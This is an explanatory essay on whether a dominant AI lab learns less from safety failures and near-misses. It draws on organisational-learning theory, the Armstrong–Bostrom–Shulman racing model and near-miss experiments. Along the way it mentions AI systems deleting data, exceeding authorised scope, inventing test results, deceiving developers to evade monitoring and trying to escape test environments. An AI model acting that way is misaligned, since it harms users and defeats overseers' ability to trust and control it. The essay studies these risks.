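# Does market dominance erode an AI developer's capacity to learn from safety failures?

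## What market dominance, near-misses and safety feedback mean

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, cannot find every safety problem before they release a model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that real-world use can produce failures that no earlier test anticipated. A lab therefore depends on safety feedback, meaning information from which it learns that its system is less safe than it believed. Some of that feedback exists only because the lab has competitors. Customers can compare its product with others and leave, and the lab can learn from failures at other companies without suffering them itself.

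Opinions differ on whether a lab far ahead of its rivals would become more careful. With no fear of being overtaken, it could hold back a release for three months, or put its best engineers on a fault that no customer has noticed. But a long lead might also remove the people and events that would have shown the lab its mistakes. Organisations with long records of success have sometimes treated near-misses as proof that their precautions worked, and a dominant lab could do the same with nobody close enough to correct it. Both effects could occur at once, because a lab can spend generously on safety and still look for problems in the wrong places.

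### Market share and capability in late 2026

Market dominance is a share of customers, revenue or users so large that rivals put little pressure on the firm. A decisive lead is a gap in capability that rivals cannot close soon, whatever the firm's market share. The two did not go together in late 2026, even though better products tend to win customers.

OpenAI led Google in users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), from August, counts monthly users, including people who opened the app only once that month, so the gap between the two products is probably wider than the figures suggest. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had called ChatGPT "the overwhelming leader in consumer AI", with six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest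 AI app.

Capability is harder to rank. ARC-AGI-3 is one of the few tests that puts the labs' models through the same setup. It places a model in interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, compares developers on a standard harness, the software that surrounds the model and feeds it each move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Developers can also use a "provider adapter", which preserves more of the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The standard scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the best scores come from ARC Prize's results table.

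| Model (developer) | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.46% |

On the standard setup, the company with the most users scored about eleven points below Anthropic. OpenAI ranked first on the best listed scores, but all three models were within three points of one another. Neither column establishes a decisive lead for any company.

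Other measures are just as unclear about which developer leads. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models jointly lead it. In the previous pair of models, OpenAI's scored 166 and Anthropic's 164, with OpenAI's ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's ahead in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own index, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable 5.2 holds first place there only at its most expensive setting, and one step down, the top models tie at 62 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models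 on 206 professional tasks in eleven fields and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, but found it poor at software engineering.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together in December 2026, with Google somewhat behind on several of these tests and no decisive leader. Public scores cover only released models, so a lab could have something better in private. OpenAI came nearest to market dominance, but its position was not as comfortable as the definition requires. CTV News reported that the company reached one billion users later than it had expected, as competition increased, and Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* presented its September conference as an attempt to catch up with rivals.

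So no lab offers a direct test of how a long lead affects learning. The evidence has to come from other industries, from experiments on people who do not run AI companies, and from how labs behave while they still have close rivals. How well each kind of evidence applies to a dominant AI developer has to be judged separately.

### Failures, near-misses and success streaks

A safety failure is an event in which an organisation's system causes harm or escapes the limits set for it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) mentions one example, an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

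Harm of this kind usually develops in stages. Wei and Heim distinguish four: a hazard, which is a flaw in the system; a situation, in which the flaw meets the outside world; a near miss; and a harm event. For example, a coding agent might sometimes confuse a test database with the live one, which is a hazard. A customer creates a situation by giving the agent the passwords to both databases. If the agent then sends a command to delete the live database, but the command fails because the password expired the day before, that is a near miss. If the password had still worked, the agent would have deleted the data, and that would have been a harm event.

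The failed command is a near-miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. If a permission check designed to block such commands had stopped it, the staff could fairly say that their safeguard had worked. It failed instead because a password had expired, which is open to interpretation. One person can count password expiry among the company's controls and conclude that the controls held, while another can say that the company was a day away from losing everything. Both descriptions fit the log file, and experiments on near-miss judgement test which one people tend to choose.

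A near-miss may also go uncounted because of how a rule defines an incident. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" and the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, both require that harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts "near harm". California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, covers some events that injure no one, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. The case of the agent with the expired password would count as an incident under the database's definition but not under either law.

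A success streak is a long run of operations without visible harm, whether earned or lucky. If the same agent has a one in a thousand chance of making a destructive error on each job, and the jobs are independent, the probability that it finishes 500 jobs without one is 0.999^500, or about 61%. An agent with that fault is therefore more likely than not to produce a streak of 500 clean jobs. The streak has to reach about 3,000 jobs before such an agent would have less than a 5% chance of producing it. Even a streak that long is evidence about only one model doing one kind of work, and labs change their models often. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. A lab that adds the old model's clean record to the new one's is counting evidence about a different system.

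### Where safety feedback comes from

A lab has seven main sources of safety feedback: its own failures, its own near-misses, its internal tests, its rivals' failures, customers who can leave, regulators, and outside researchers. A lead would affect some of these differently from others.

The lab's own failures, near-misses and tests do not depend on competition, and one can lead to another. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The feedback worked here, though a test built around a known fault is a weak guide to unknown ones. A large lead would not have stopped OpenAI from building this test. It could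 only change how seriously the staff took the incident and how much delay they would accept to fix the cause.

Internal monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harms are spread so thinly across users that developers learn of them only when the affected people complain. A large market share should help here. If a fault affected one user in a hundred million each week, a company with 1.2 billion weekly users would have about twelve cases a week, while a company with ten million would wait ten weeks, on average, for its first. This counts against the argument that dominance deprives a lab of feedback, but a larger company benefits only if someone collects the reports. Wei and Heim found that some developers had no channel for users to report harm,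 and that existing forms did not always capture what had happened.

When customers can switch to a rival, a developer that ignores their complaints risks losing contracts, which gives it a reason to act. Where no rival offers a comparable product, unhappy customers can still complain, but the developer loses little business by ignoring them. Even in a competitive market, customers mainly leave over harms that they notice and bear themselves. If an AI agent damages a third party's systems while doing excellent work for a client, the client may well renew its contract.

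Researchers use the term "learning from others" for changing one's own practice after another organisation's failure. A market leader with close competitors keeps this source of learning in full. A lab with a decisive lead loses part of it, because its models do things that no other company's models can do and it will usually be the first to meet whatever goes wrong. The labs behind it can still study its accidents. In December 2026, three labs were close enough that a serious failure at one was directly relevant to the other two.

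Regulators and outside researchers may need a competitive market to do good work. A regulator that inspects several comparable labs can ask why one skips a test that the others run. If one lab refuses a researcher access, the researcher can study another lab's model. If a single company has the only system worth studying, regulators and researchers depend on it for access and data, and possibly for income.

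### The claim as a chain

The pessimistic view of a long lead consists of several claims, and it helps to separate them:

1. The leading lab has a success streak.
2. It reads near-misses as successes.
3. Its lead weakens the rivals and critics who would otherwise correct it.
4. It therefore looks less hard for faults.
5. Outside reporting and review can replace the feedback it has lost.

Each link in the argument needs its own evidence, because any one could be false even if the others are true. The first can be checked against the record of accidents. If newspapers report a lab's accidents every month, the lab has no accident-free streak to misread as a sign of safety, however large its market lead.

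Psychological experiments can provide evidence on the second link. When the misreading continues for years, it is called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because no harm has followed it. But this can happen in any organisation that has been lucky for long enough, including a small firm in a crowded market.

Only the third link concerns dominance itself. Without it, the argument is about success in general, and breaking up the leader or catching up with it would do nothing for safety. Supporting that link would require comparing organisations under more and less competitive pressure. Those comparisons should measure market share and capability separately, because a large market share mainly weakens customers' threat to leave, while a decisive capability lead mainly deprives the leader of comparable failures to learn from.

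The fourth link is about conduct, such as how many tests a lab runs and whether it delays a release over an unexplained result. The optimists' case is strongest here. Someone could accept the first three links and still expect the leader to search harder for safety problems, because it has the time and money and its rivals do not.

The last link is a claim about remedies, and it does not follow from the other four. Incident reporting means telling a body outside the organisation about failures or near-misses, whether required or voluntary. Adversarial review is examination by people whose job is to find faults and who do not answer to those they review. Either might be worth having even if a market lead does not harm learning. But reporting has a weakness if the second link is true. A lab has to recognise a near-miss before it can report one, and staff who have classed the expired password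 as "controls held" will have nothing to report. Adversarial reviewers can look for near-misses the lab has not recognised, but only if they have access to its records.

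## Theories of why a long lead could help or harm learning

The case for harm begins with a theory of when organisations look for improvements. Richard Cyert and James March, who studied how firms make decisions, argued that managers set a target, such as a profit or a defect rate, and start searching for better methods when results fall short of it. Levinthal and March (1993) build on this theory in *The Myopia of Learning*, arguing that success reduces search, raises the target and increases slack, the money and staff time that an organisation could do without. Failure has the opposite effects.

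Whether a lab looks for the causes of its near-misses depends a lot on what its safety target counts. A lab that aims for no more than one harmful incident a year, and has a year with none, has beaten its target even if it also had ten near-misses, so nobody looks for a cause. If the target were instead no more than five near-misses a year, the same ten events would put the lab well over its limit and prompt its engineers to investigate.

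Rising targets could keep a successful lab searching for improvements, but their effect depends on where they come from. Levinthal and March distinguish organisations that judge themselves against their own past from those that judge themselves against the best performers in their field, and so usually fall short. A lab with close rivals faces the second comparison automatically. If a rival halves the rate at which its agents delete the wrong files, customers come to expect the lower rate, and a lab that was content with its own figure has to improve it. A lab with a decisive lead in capability may still be behind on safety, so it loses this pressure only if its staff assume that leading in capability means leading in safety, or think the less capable labs are too backward to be worth comparing.

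Levinthal and March report that people who fall short of their target tend to take more risks, at least until survival is in question. A lab struggling to match a rival will search harder, but it may be looking for a faster way to release its model. Slack can also fund safety work that no recent accident has prompted, such as a team that spends six months attacking the company's own models. A long run of success therefore weakens one motive to look for safety problems but provides resources for finding them. The theory does not establish which effect is larger.

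### How success distorts experience

Levinthal and March also describe how success changes the experience people learn from. As people settle into work they are good at, they fail less often and tend to expect similar success in other work. A lab whose coding agents have gone two years without a serious error might expect the same from agents that order drugs for a hospital. The problem is worse with very rare disasters, because people hardly ever experience one. Levinthal and March give the example of nuclear safety, where most workers will probably come to believe that they can keep a plant safer than they really can.

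Promotion adds to the distortion. If 100 project leaders each run ten releases, with a 5% chance of serious failure in each release, about 60 of them will have no failures, since 0.95^10 is about 0.60. If the company promotes only from those 60, none of its senior managers will have had a failure in the releases they ran, although the true rate is one in twenty. The other 40 or so, who have seen that failures happen, will have less influence. Levinthal and March call this under-sampling failure.

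Estimates of risk at NASA differed in a way consistent with this argument. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Promotion may not be the reason for the difference. Feynman thought management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability, and he left open whether it did so for its own use or for outsiders.

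All of this could happen in any successful organisation, but what Levinthal and March call the traps of power depend on market dominance. A firm with a strong market position can impose its products and policies on others instead of adapting to them. It gets better at influencing its surroundings and worse at responding to them, which matters little until something happens that it cannot influence. Levinthal and March also note that manufacturers are less likely to fix a product's flaws when customers adapt to them. For example, if an AI agent sometimes invents test results, its users may learn to rerun every test themselves and stop complaining, even though the agent still invents results.

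Dominance could also improve the quality of the complaints a firm receives. Levinthal and March use the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, in which dissatisfied customers leave, and voice, in which they stay and press for improvement. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the firm is left with those who demand less. A bank that checks every action of its AI agents will find more faults than a hobbyist will. In a competitive market, the bank may take its business elsewhere. If it has no alternative, it will keep sending bug reports, and the dominant lab can learn from them if it makes the effort to pay attention.

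The economist John Hicks doubted that monopolists would make much effort, writing in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". He reasoned that a monopolist gains little from getting every decision exactly right, and may find the effort more unpleasant than the gain is worth. Similarly, comfortable staff at an AI lab might put off work such as tracing an odd result in a safety test.

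One objection is that a monopoly's owners have as much reason as any other owners to stop waste, since a wasted million costs them just as much. But a competitive firm that wastes enough money goes bankrupt, whereas a monopoly can carry on for years. Its owners also have no similar firm against which to judge the managers. A quiet life does require secure profits, so the theory may not describe a lab that has to keep raising money for its next model. It also applies to dominance in the market, not to a lead in capability. A lab with a large capability lead and few paying customers would not have those secure profits.

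Even a well-run firm has a reason to change less as it succeeds. Rasmusen (1992) assumes that managers judge new ideas with some error, and that an idea picked at random would be worse than what the firm already does. An idea that looks only slightly better is therefore probably no better, and managers should reject it. Suppose, for example, that the average idea is 10 points worse than current practice, and that managers' estimates contain as much random error as there is real variation between ideas. The best guess at an idea's value is then halfway between −10 and the managers' estimate, so the idea is worth adopting only if the estimate exceeds +10. For a more successful firm, whose current practice is 30 points better than the average idea, the estimate must exceed +30. Rasmusen concludes that more successful firms will, other things equal, spend less on research and adopt fewer innovations.

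A new safety procedure is an innovation in this sense. The lab is right to demand strong evidence before changing anything if its record reflects good practice. But if the record was partly luck, the lab will demand too much evidence and reject changes that would have helped.

### Cutting margins after each success

Success can also lead an organisation to take more risk in small steps. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, call this fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have partly inconsistent goals, and both try to learn from experience. After a run of successes, they come to believe that another success is more likely, and they adjust the system accordingly. Each adjustment lowers the real chance of success, and they keep making adjustments until something serious fails.

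For example, a lab might start with a 0.1% risk of serious harm per release, then cut its testing after each clean release, making the next one 10% riskier. After thirty releases it would still have an 85% chance of a clean record, but the thirty-first would carry a 1.7% risk. The lab would more likely than not have caused serious harm by the forty-fifth release, compared with the 693rd if it had left its testing unchanged. Each clean release lengthens the lab's safety record even though its testing has become weaker, so anyone who judges the testing by that record will approve the next cut.

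Feynman found something like this in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing. It later applied the rule to components instead of whole engines, because it replaced major parts so often. Then inspectors found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit for those blades, which left no margin. Officials could defend the limit by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Officials eventually argued that only a completely fractured blade counted as a failure. By that definition no engine had yet failed, even though NASA had not changed the engine.

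An AI lab could redefine near-misses in the same way. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, staff might at first record this as a failure of the model, but a year later record the same kind of event as a success for the firewall.

It is less clear that a lead would encourage fine-tuning. People cut safety margins to save time or money, and close rivals give them a strong reason to do both. A lab with a decisive lead would be freer to leave its margins alone. But it still has budgets and launch dates, and the longer it goes without a failure, the harder its safety staff will find it to justify delaying a release for a test that has never found a problem.

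### What a clean record can establish

Near-misses can add a lot to what a lab learns from a clean record. Suppose a lab has run 200 test campaigns, each giving a model several weeks of realistic work with access to outside systems. None caused harm, but ten included a near-miss, and each near-miss had a one in five chance of ending in harm.

If the staff count all 200 campaigns as successes, they can estimate the risk with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule starts by assuming that every level of risk between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After *n* trials with *f* failures, the estimated chance that the next trial fails is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no failures in 200 trials, that is 1/202, or about 0.5%.

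Counting the near-misses doubles the first estimate. Ten near-misses, each with a one in five chance of harm, would produce two harmful events on average, and two in 200 is 1%. The chance that all ten would end harmlessly was 0.8^10, or about 11%. If nine labs had each been through the same ten near-misses, only about one would still have a clean record. Its staff would think much more highly of their methods than staff at the other eight labs would of theirs, even though the methods were no better.

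The 1% figure is rough. A count of ten is compatible with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 near-misses per 200 campaigns, which would put the risk between 0.5% and 1.8%. The one-in-five figure is also a judgement. An engineer who judged it to be one in fifty would estimate the risk at 0.1%, lower than the estimate that ignored near-misses. Near-misses help a lab only if its staff judge honestly how close each one came.

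Statisticians have a more cautious way to read a clean record, called the rule of three. It uses the same calculation as for the coding agent's streak of clean jobs, but solves for the risk per trial, *p*, above which a record this clean would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. For 200 clean campaigns the limit is 1.5%, so the record never ruled out the true risk of 1%. The lab would be wrong to treat 0.5% as a measured risk. Feynman likewise argued that a string of perfect rocket flights can only put an upper limit on the risk, while near failures allow a reasonable estimate.

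Rivals give a lab more trials to learn from. If five similar labs each run 200 campaigns and none causes harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, on the risk per campaign. If the true risk were 1%, the five labs should expect ten harmful events in total, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 23,000. A single lab running 200 campaigns would have a 13% chance of seeing none. A lab that follows the other four's results would therefore almost certainly learn that the risk is higher than 0.3%, even if it has had no harmful events itself.

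A dominant lab that has taken over the others' customers may run all 1,000 campaigns itself, which gives it as much data as the five labs had together, but with less variety. Suppose a fault has a 30% chance of being present in any one design, and causes harm in 1% of campaigns when it is present. If the dominant lab's design has the fault, 1,000 campaigns will almost certainly reveal it, whereas a lab with only 200 campaigns would have an 87% chance of finding it. But there is a 70% chance that the dominant lab's design does not have the fault, in which case the lab learns nothing about it. Its overall chance of discovering the fault is therefore about 30%, compared with a 78% chance that at least one of five labs with independent designs and 200 campaigns each would discover it.

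Size therefore helps a lab more with finding faults in its current design, while competition does more to reveal faults the lab doesn't have yet. Because labs replace their models so often, a fault absent from this year's model may appear in the next one, and a dominant lab would have no warning of it. Competition is less of an advantage if labs all train their models in much the same way, since their faults would then tend to appear together.

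The dominant lab also loses independent observers. At the same rate of near-misses, its 1,000 campaigns would produce about fifty, and if its staff follow a rule that wrongly records near-misses as successes, they will misfile all of them. Five labs might all make the same mistake, but each would have to make it separately, and one lab that recorded its near-misses correctly and published them could alert the others.

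### How a lead could buy safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal argument on the other side. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

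A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them the lead. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* minus the lead. It then has two options:

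- It can undercut the leader, win, and succeed with a probability just below *s* − lead.
- It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*.

Undercutting is worthwhile if *s* − lead > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > lead/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it sets its safety level at lead/*e*, capped at 1. This matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

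With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it undercuts the leader or stands back. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the second team would get 0.3 by standing back, but it could get almost 0.4 by setting its own safety level just under 0.4 and winning. The leader would therefore risk losing the race by being more cautious. The table shows the leader's safety level for other leads.

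| Lead in capability | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When every team's capability is public, adding competitors raises the chance of disaster because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 1, the paper's formula gives an overall chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

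Armstrong and colleagues also find that information about capabilities increases the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own, and to 42% if all capabilities are public. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions that it would not have if it were guessing. This does not contradict the theories of learning, because they concern information about how safe a system is rather than who is ahead.

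The model supports the common argument that a lead gives a developer time for safety, but only for a lead in capability. It does not include market share. When three labs are as close in capability as they were in December 2026, the model gives no reason to expect more caution from the one with the most users.

A delay can also produce evidence, which the model does not cover. If the lab in the earlier example can run 50 campaigns a month, a three-month delay gives it 150 more. If those also pass without harm, the rule of three lowers the upper limit on the risk from 1.5% to about 0.9%. If they produce a run of near-misses, the lab learns of the problem before release. A lab with a rival one month behind might not wait for this evidence.

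A leader may also have a stronger motive to pay for safety research. Levinthal and March describe the search for new methods as a public good, because successful discoveries spread to other organisations while the discoverer bears the cost and the risk. Each firm is therefore tempted to wait and copy. A lab far ahead of its rivals has nobody to copy when it is the first to meet a problem, and if it also has most of the customers, it gets most of the benefit from solving that problem.

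### The missing step in the racing model

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team gets exactly the safety level it chooses. A leader that sets its safety at 0.4 knows that it faces a 60% chance of disaster. It has nothing to learn about its own risk, so it cannot misread a near-miss. The model also covers only one race, so no team can build up a streak of successes. They list uncertainty about safety levels among the refinements a fuller model could include.

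Adding a simple error to the model shows how a longer lead might help in some cases and harm in others. Suppose the leader's real safety is the level it aims for, minus an overestimate that may grow with its lead. With enmity at 0.5, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the level it aims for from 0.4 to 1, which is complete safety. The longer lead would reduce real safety only if it also increased the overestimate by more than 0.6, which would be an enormous misjudgement. Once the lead passes 0.5, however, the leader cannot aim any higher, so any further growth in the overestimate reduces real safety.

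The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured enmity between AI labs on this scale. But the calculation shows that both theories could be right, each for leads of a different size. A lab that pulls a few months ahead in a dangerous race might become much safer. If its lead then grew to five years and it had no accidents, it might slowly become less safe, even while spending as much on precautions as before.

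### What each theory would lead an observer to expect

Somebody with access to a lab's records could test these theories. Researchers have tested versions of several of them on firms in other industries.

| Theory | What an observer should find |
|---|---|
| Search starts below target (Cyert and March) | Investigations follow harmful incidents, and seldom follow near-misses that no target counts |
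| Success distorts experience (Levinthal and March) | Senior managers with clean records give lower estimates of risk than the engineers who run the tests |
| Fine-tuning (Starbuck and Milliken) | Release criteria loosen in small steps after clean releases, and tighten only after a serious failure |
| The quiet life (Hicks) | Fixes for reported faults take longer as customers lose alternatives |
| Rational conservatism (Rasmusen) | The lab demands stronger evidence for changing a procedure as its record improves |
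| Racing model (Armstrong and colleagues) | Precautions before release increase as the lead grows, and shrink when a rival catches up |

Fine-tuning and the racing model come closest to conflicting directly, and an observer could look for that conflict during a long lead without accidents. The observer would need to measure both how long the lab tests a model and what result it requires before release. A leader might test for six months instead of two, as the racing model implies, and still release a model with a fault that would have stopped the release of an earlier model.

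A count of near-misses would be hard to interpret. If a lab recorded forty last year and ten this year, its models may have become safer, or its staff may have stopped looking or changed what they record. Dividing the count by the number of test campaigns would solve only part of this problem. A better check would be to plant known faults in test systems without telling the testers and measure what share they find. If that share fell as the lab's lead grew, that would be evidence that the lab had become worse at finding faults, even if it had never caused harm.

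## Experiments on how people judge near-misses

After an accident, it is hard to tell whether the people involved misjudged the risk or were unlucky, because the events happened only once. In an experiment, researchers can show a similar decision to several groups, vary how it turned out, and compare the judgements. Experiments therefore provide the most direct evidence on whether people interpret near-misses as successes, which is the second step in the argument about dominant labs.

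People judge a decision partly by its outcome, even when the outcome was down to chance. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to evaluate a doctor's decision to perform a bypass operation. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated the question. One group read that 8% of patients die from the operation and that this patient's operation succeeded. The other group read that 2% die and that this patient died. On a scale from −3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one), the first group rated the decision 1.66 on average and the second rated it 0.88, although the second group's doctor had taken the smaller risk. The gap was similar in a later round of the survey.

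A near-miss is harder to judge, because it ends well but includes a warning. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed. The NASA participants made the same error, so experience with risky projects did not prevent it.

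These ratings can affect promotions as well as the manager's reputation. If a company promotes project leaders with clean records, as in the earlier example of 100 leaders, it will promote those who had near-misses along with those who had none. Dillon and Tinsley argue that when nobody holds a manager accountable for a near-miss, both the manager and the organisation miss a chance to learn.

Kirshner (2021), a researcher outside their group, found that the error varies with how people think about the event. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* reports four studies comparing abstract thinking with attention to concrete details. In the first, people who thought more abstractly gave the near-miss manager lower ratings. In the second, he prompted participants to think in one way or the other, and those steered towards details were more lenient. Kirshner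 attributes this to details distracting people from the base rate, meaning how often such situations end badly. An engineer reading the log of one escaped agent might likewise be easier to reassure than a colleague who asks how often agents get that far.

### Calculated risk and felt risk

Dillon and Tinsley also tested whether near-misses change what people do. Participants planned the daily operations of a vehicle on a simulated space mission and could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. Everyone saw data on past failures, and all but one group also saw a final paragraph about near-misses. Those who read about near-misses were more inclined to choose the riskier option.

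To explain this, Dillon and Tinsley distinguish calculated risk, the probability of failure that the data support, from felt risk, how dangerous the situation seems. A driver who has crossed an icy bridge every morning for a month may estimate the same odds of a skid as on the first day but no longer slow down, because his felt risk has fallen.

The participants may instead have been revising their estimates sensibly, since a mission that comes through unharmed is some evidence of safety. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering the probability they gave to failure. They speculate that felt risk comes from associations with remembered outcomes, whereas people calculate risk by following rules. Dillon's later article, *Close encounters*, proposes that near-misses mainly change how bad people expect the consequences to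 be.

If they are right, an AI lab could write the same 2% in its risk assessment before and after a near-miss and still become more willing to release the model. An outside reviewer who checked only the percentage would miss this change, so the reviewer would also have to ask whether the lab now accepts a risk it would have refused a year earlier.

But feeling safer after a near-miss is sometimes justified. Suppose a lab has usually had one near-miss a year, and one of its last five did harm, so it can expect about 0.2 harmful events a year. Then it has four near-misses in a single year, all harmless. One in nine has now done harm instead of one in five, so the staff can reasonably see each near-miss as less dangerous than before. But if four a year is the new rate, the lab should expect about 0.44 harmful events a year, more than twice the old figure. The staff go wrong only if they notice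 that each near-miss ended well and ignore how many there were.

### Two ways to describe the same event

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that whether a near-miss makes people bolder depends on how they interpret it. People who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of later hazards and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect. They found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with differing expertise in the hazards.

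Dillon calls the first reading a resilient near-miss, because people conclude that the system can withstand the hazard, and the second a vulnerable near-miss. Both readings can fit the same facts. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a town, the houses' survival seems to support the resilient reading. But the storm weakened for reasons unrelated to the houses, and a resident who considers what it would have done at full strength has a reason to buy shutters.

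Experts also tended to see near-misses as signs of resilience. In an earlier study of hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who had information about a near-miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that this was true of specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters as well as the general public, and that both groups were also less willing to evacuate.

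It is less clear that seeing a near-miss as a sign of vulnerability makes people more careful than they would have been without one. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) compared people who heard of a harmless near-miss, people who heard of one with obvious bad effects, and people who heard of none. The first group took fewer protective measures than either of the others. They were also more optimistic in general, which explained at least part of the difference, but had the same appetite for risk. A frightening account of a near-miss may therefore only prevent false reassurance.

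In a company, the people who first describe a near-miss strongly influence how others interpret it. In the earlier example of the expired password, an engineer could title the report "Access controls prevented deletion" or "Agent tried to delete live data; expired password stopped it". The engineer's manager may then reduce the report to one line for the executives who decide on the release, and those executives may never see the log.

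The engineer and the manager may both have reasons to prefer the first title, since the second prompts questions about their work and could delay the release. A lab far ahead of its rivals would lose less from a delay, but fewer outsiders may be able to insist on the second title.

### What made people notice near-misses

In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) also looked for ways to correct the error. They ran three studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. Before showing participants a near-miss, the researchers used subtle prompts to make them feel accountable, see the project as important or become more averse to risk. These prompts made participants examine the near-miss more critically.

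Dillon and Tinsley then worked with Peter Madsen and Edward Rogers on *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), which combined experiments with NASA records. In anomaly reports from uncrewed missions, staff reported near-misses more often when NASA put more emphasis on safety (a stronger "safety climate") and when more was at stake in the project. Each factor had its own effect, and the two also interacted.

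Reporting rates alone cannot explain why this happened, because important missions may be more ambitious and so have more near-misses to report. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers control which events participants see. In the follow-up experiments, safety climate and high stakes each made people more likely to distinguish a near-miss from a success.

None of these remedies needs a competitor, so the managers of a dominant lab could use them all. But they would have to want to, and the first experiments suggest that they may not see any near-misses to worry about. A short prompt in an experiment also differs from a message that staff have heard every week for three years. By then, staff may judge whether the message is sincere based on whether anyone has ever delayed a release because of it.

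### How a run of success affects expectations

A success streak might make people overconfident even without near-misses. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025) reports five experiments on this with more than 12,000 people. Participants predicted five tosses of a fair coin, so only luck decided how many they got right. They then estimated how many of 20 further tosses they would predict correctly. The rational answer is ten, whatever their earlier results, but each additional correct prediction raised their estimate by between 0.67 and 1.2.

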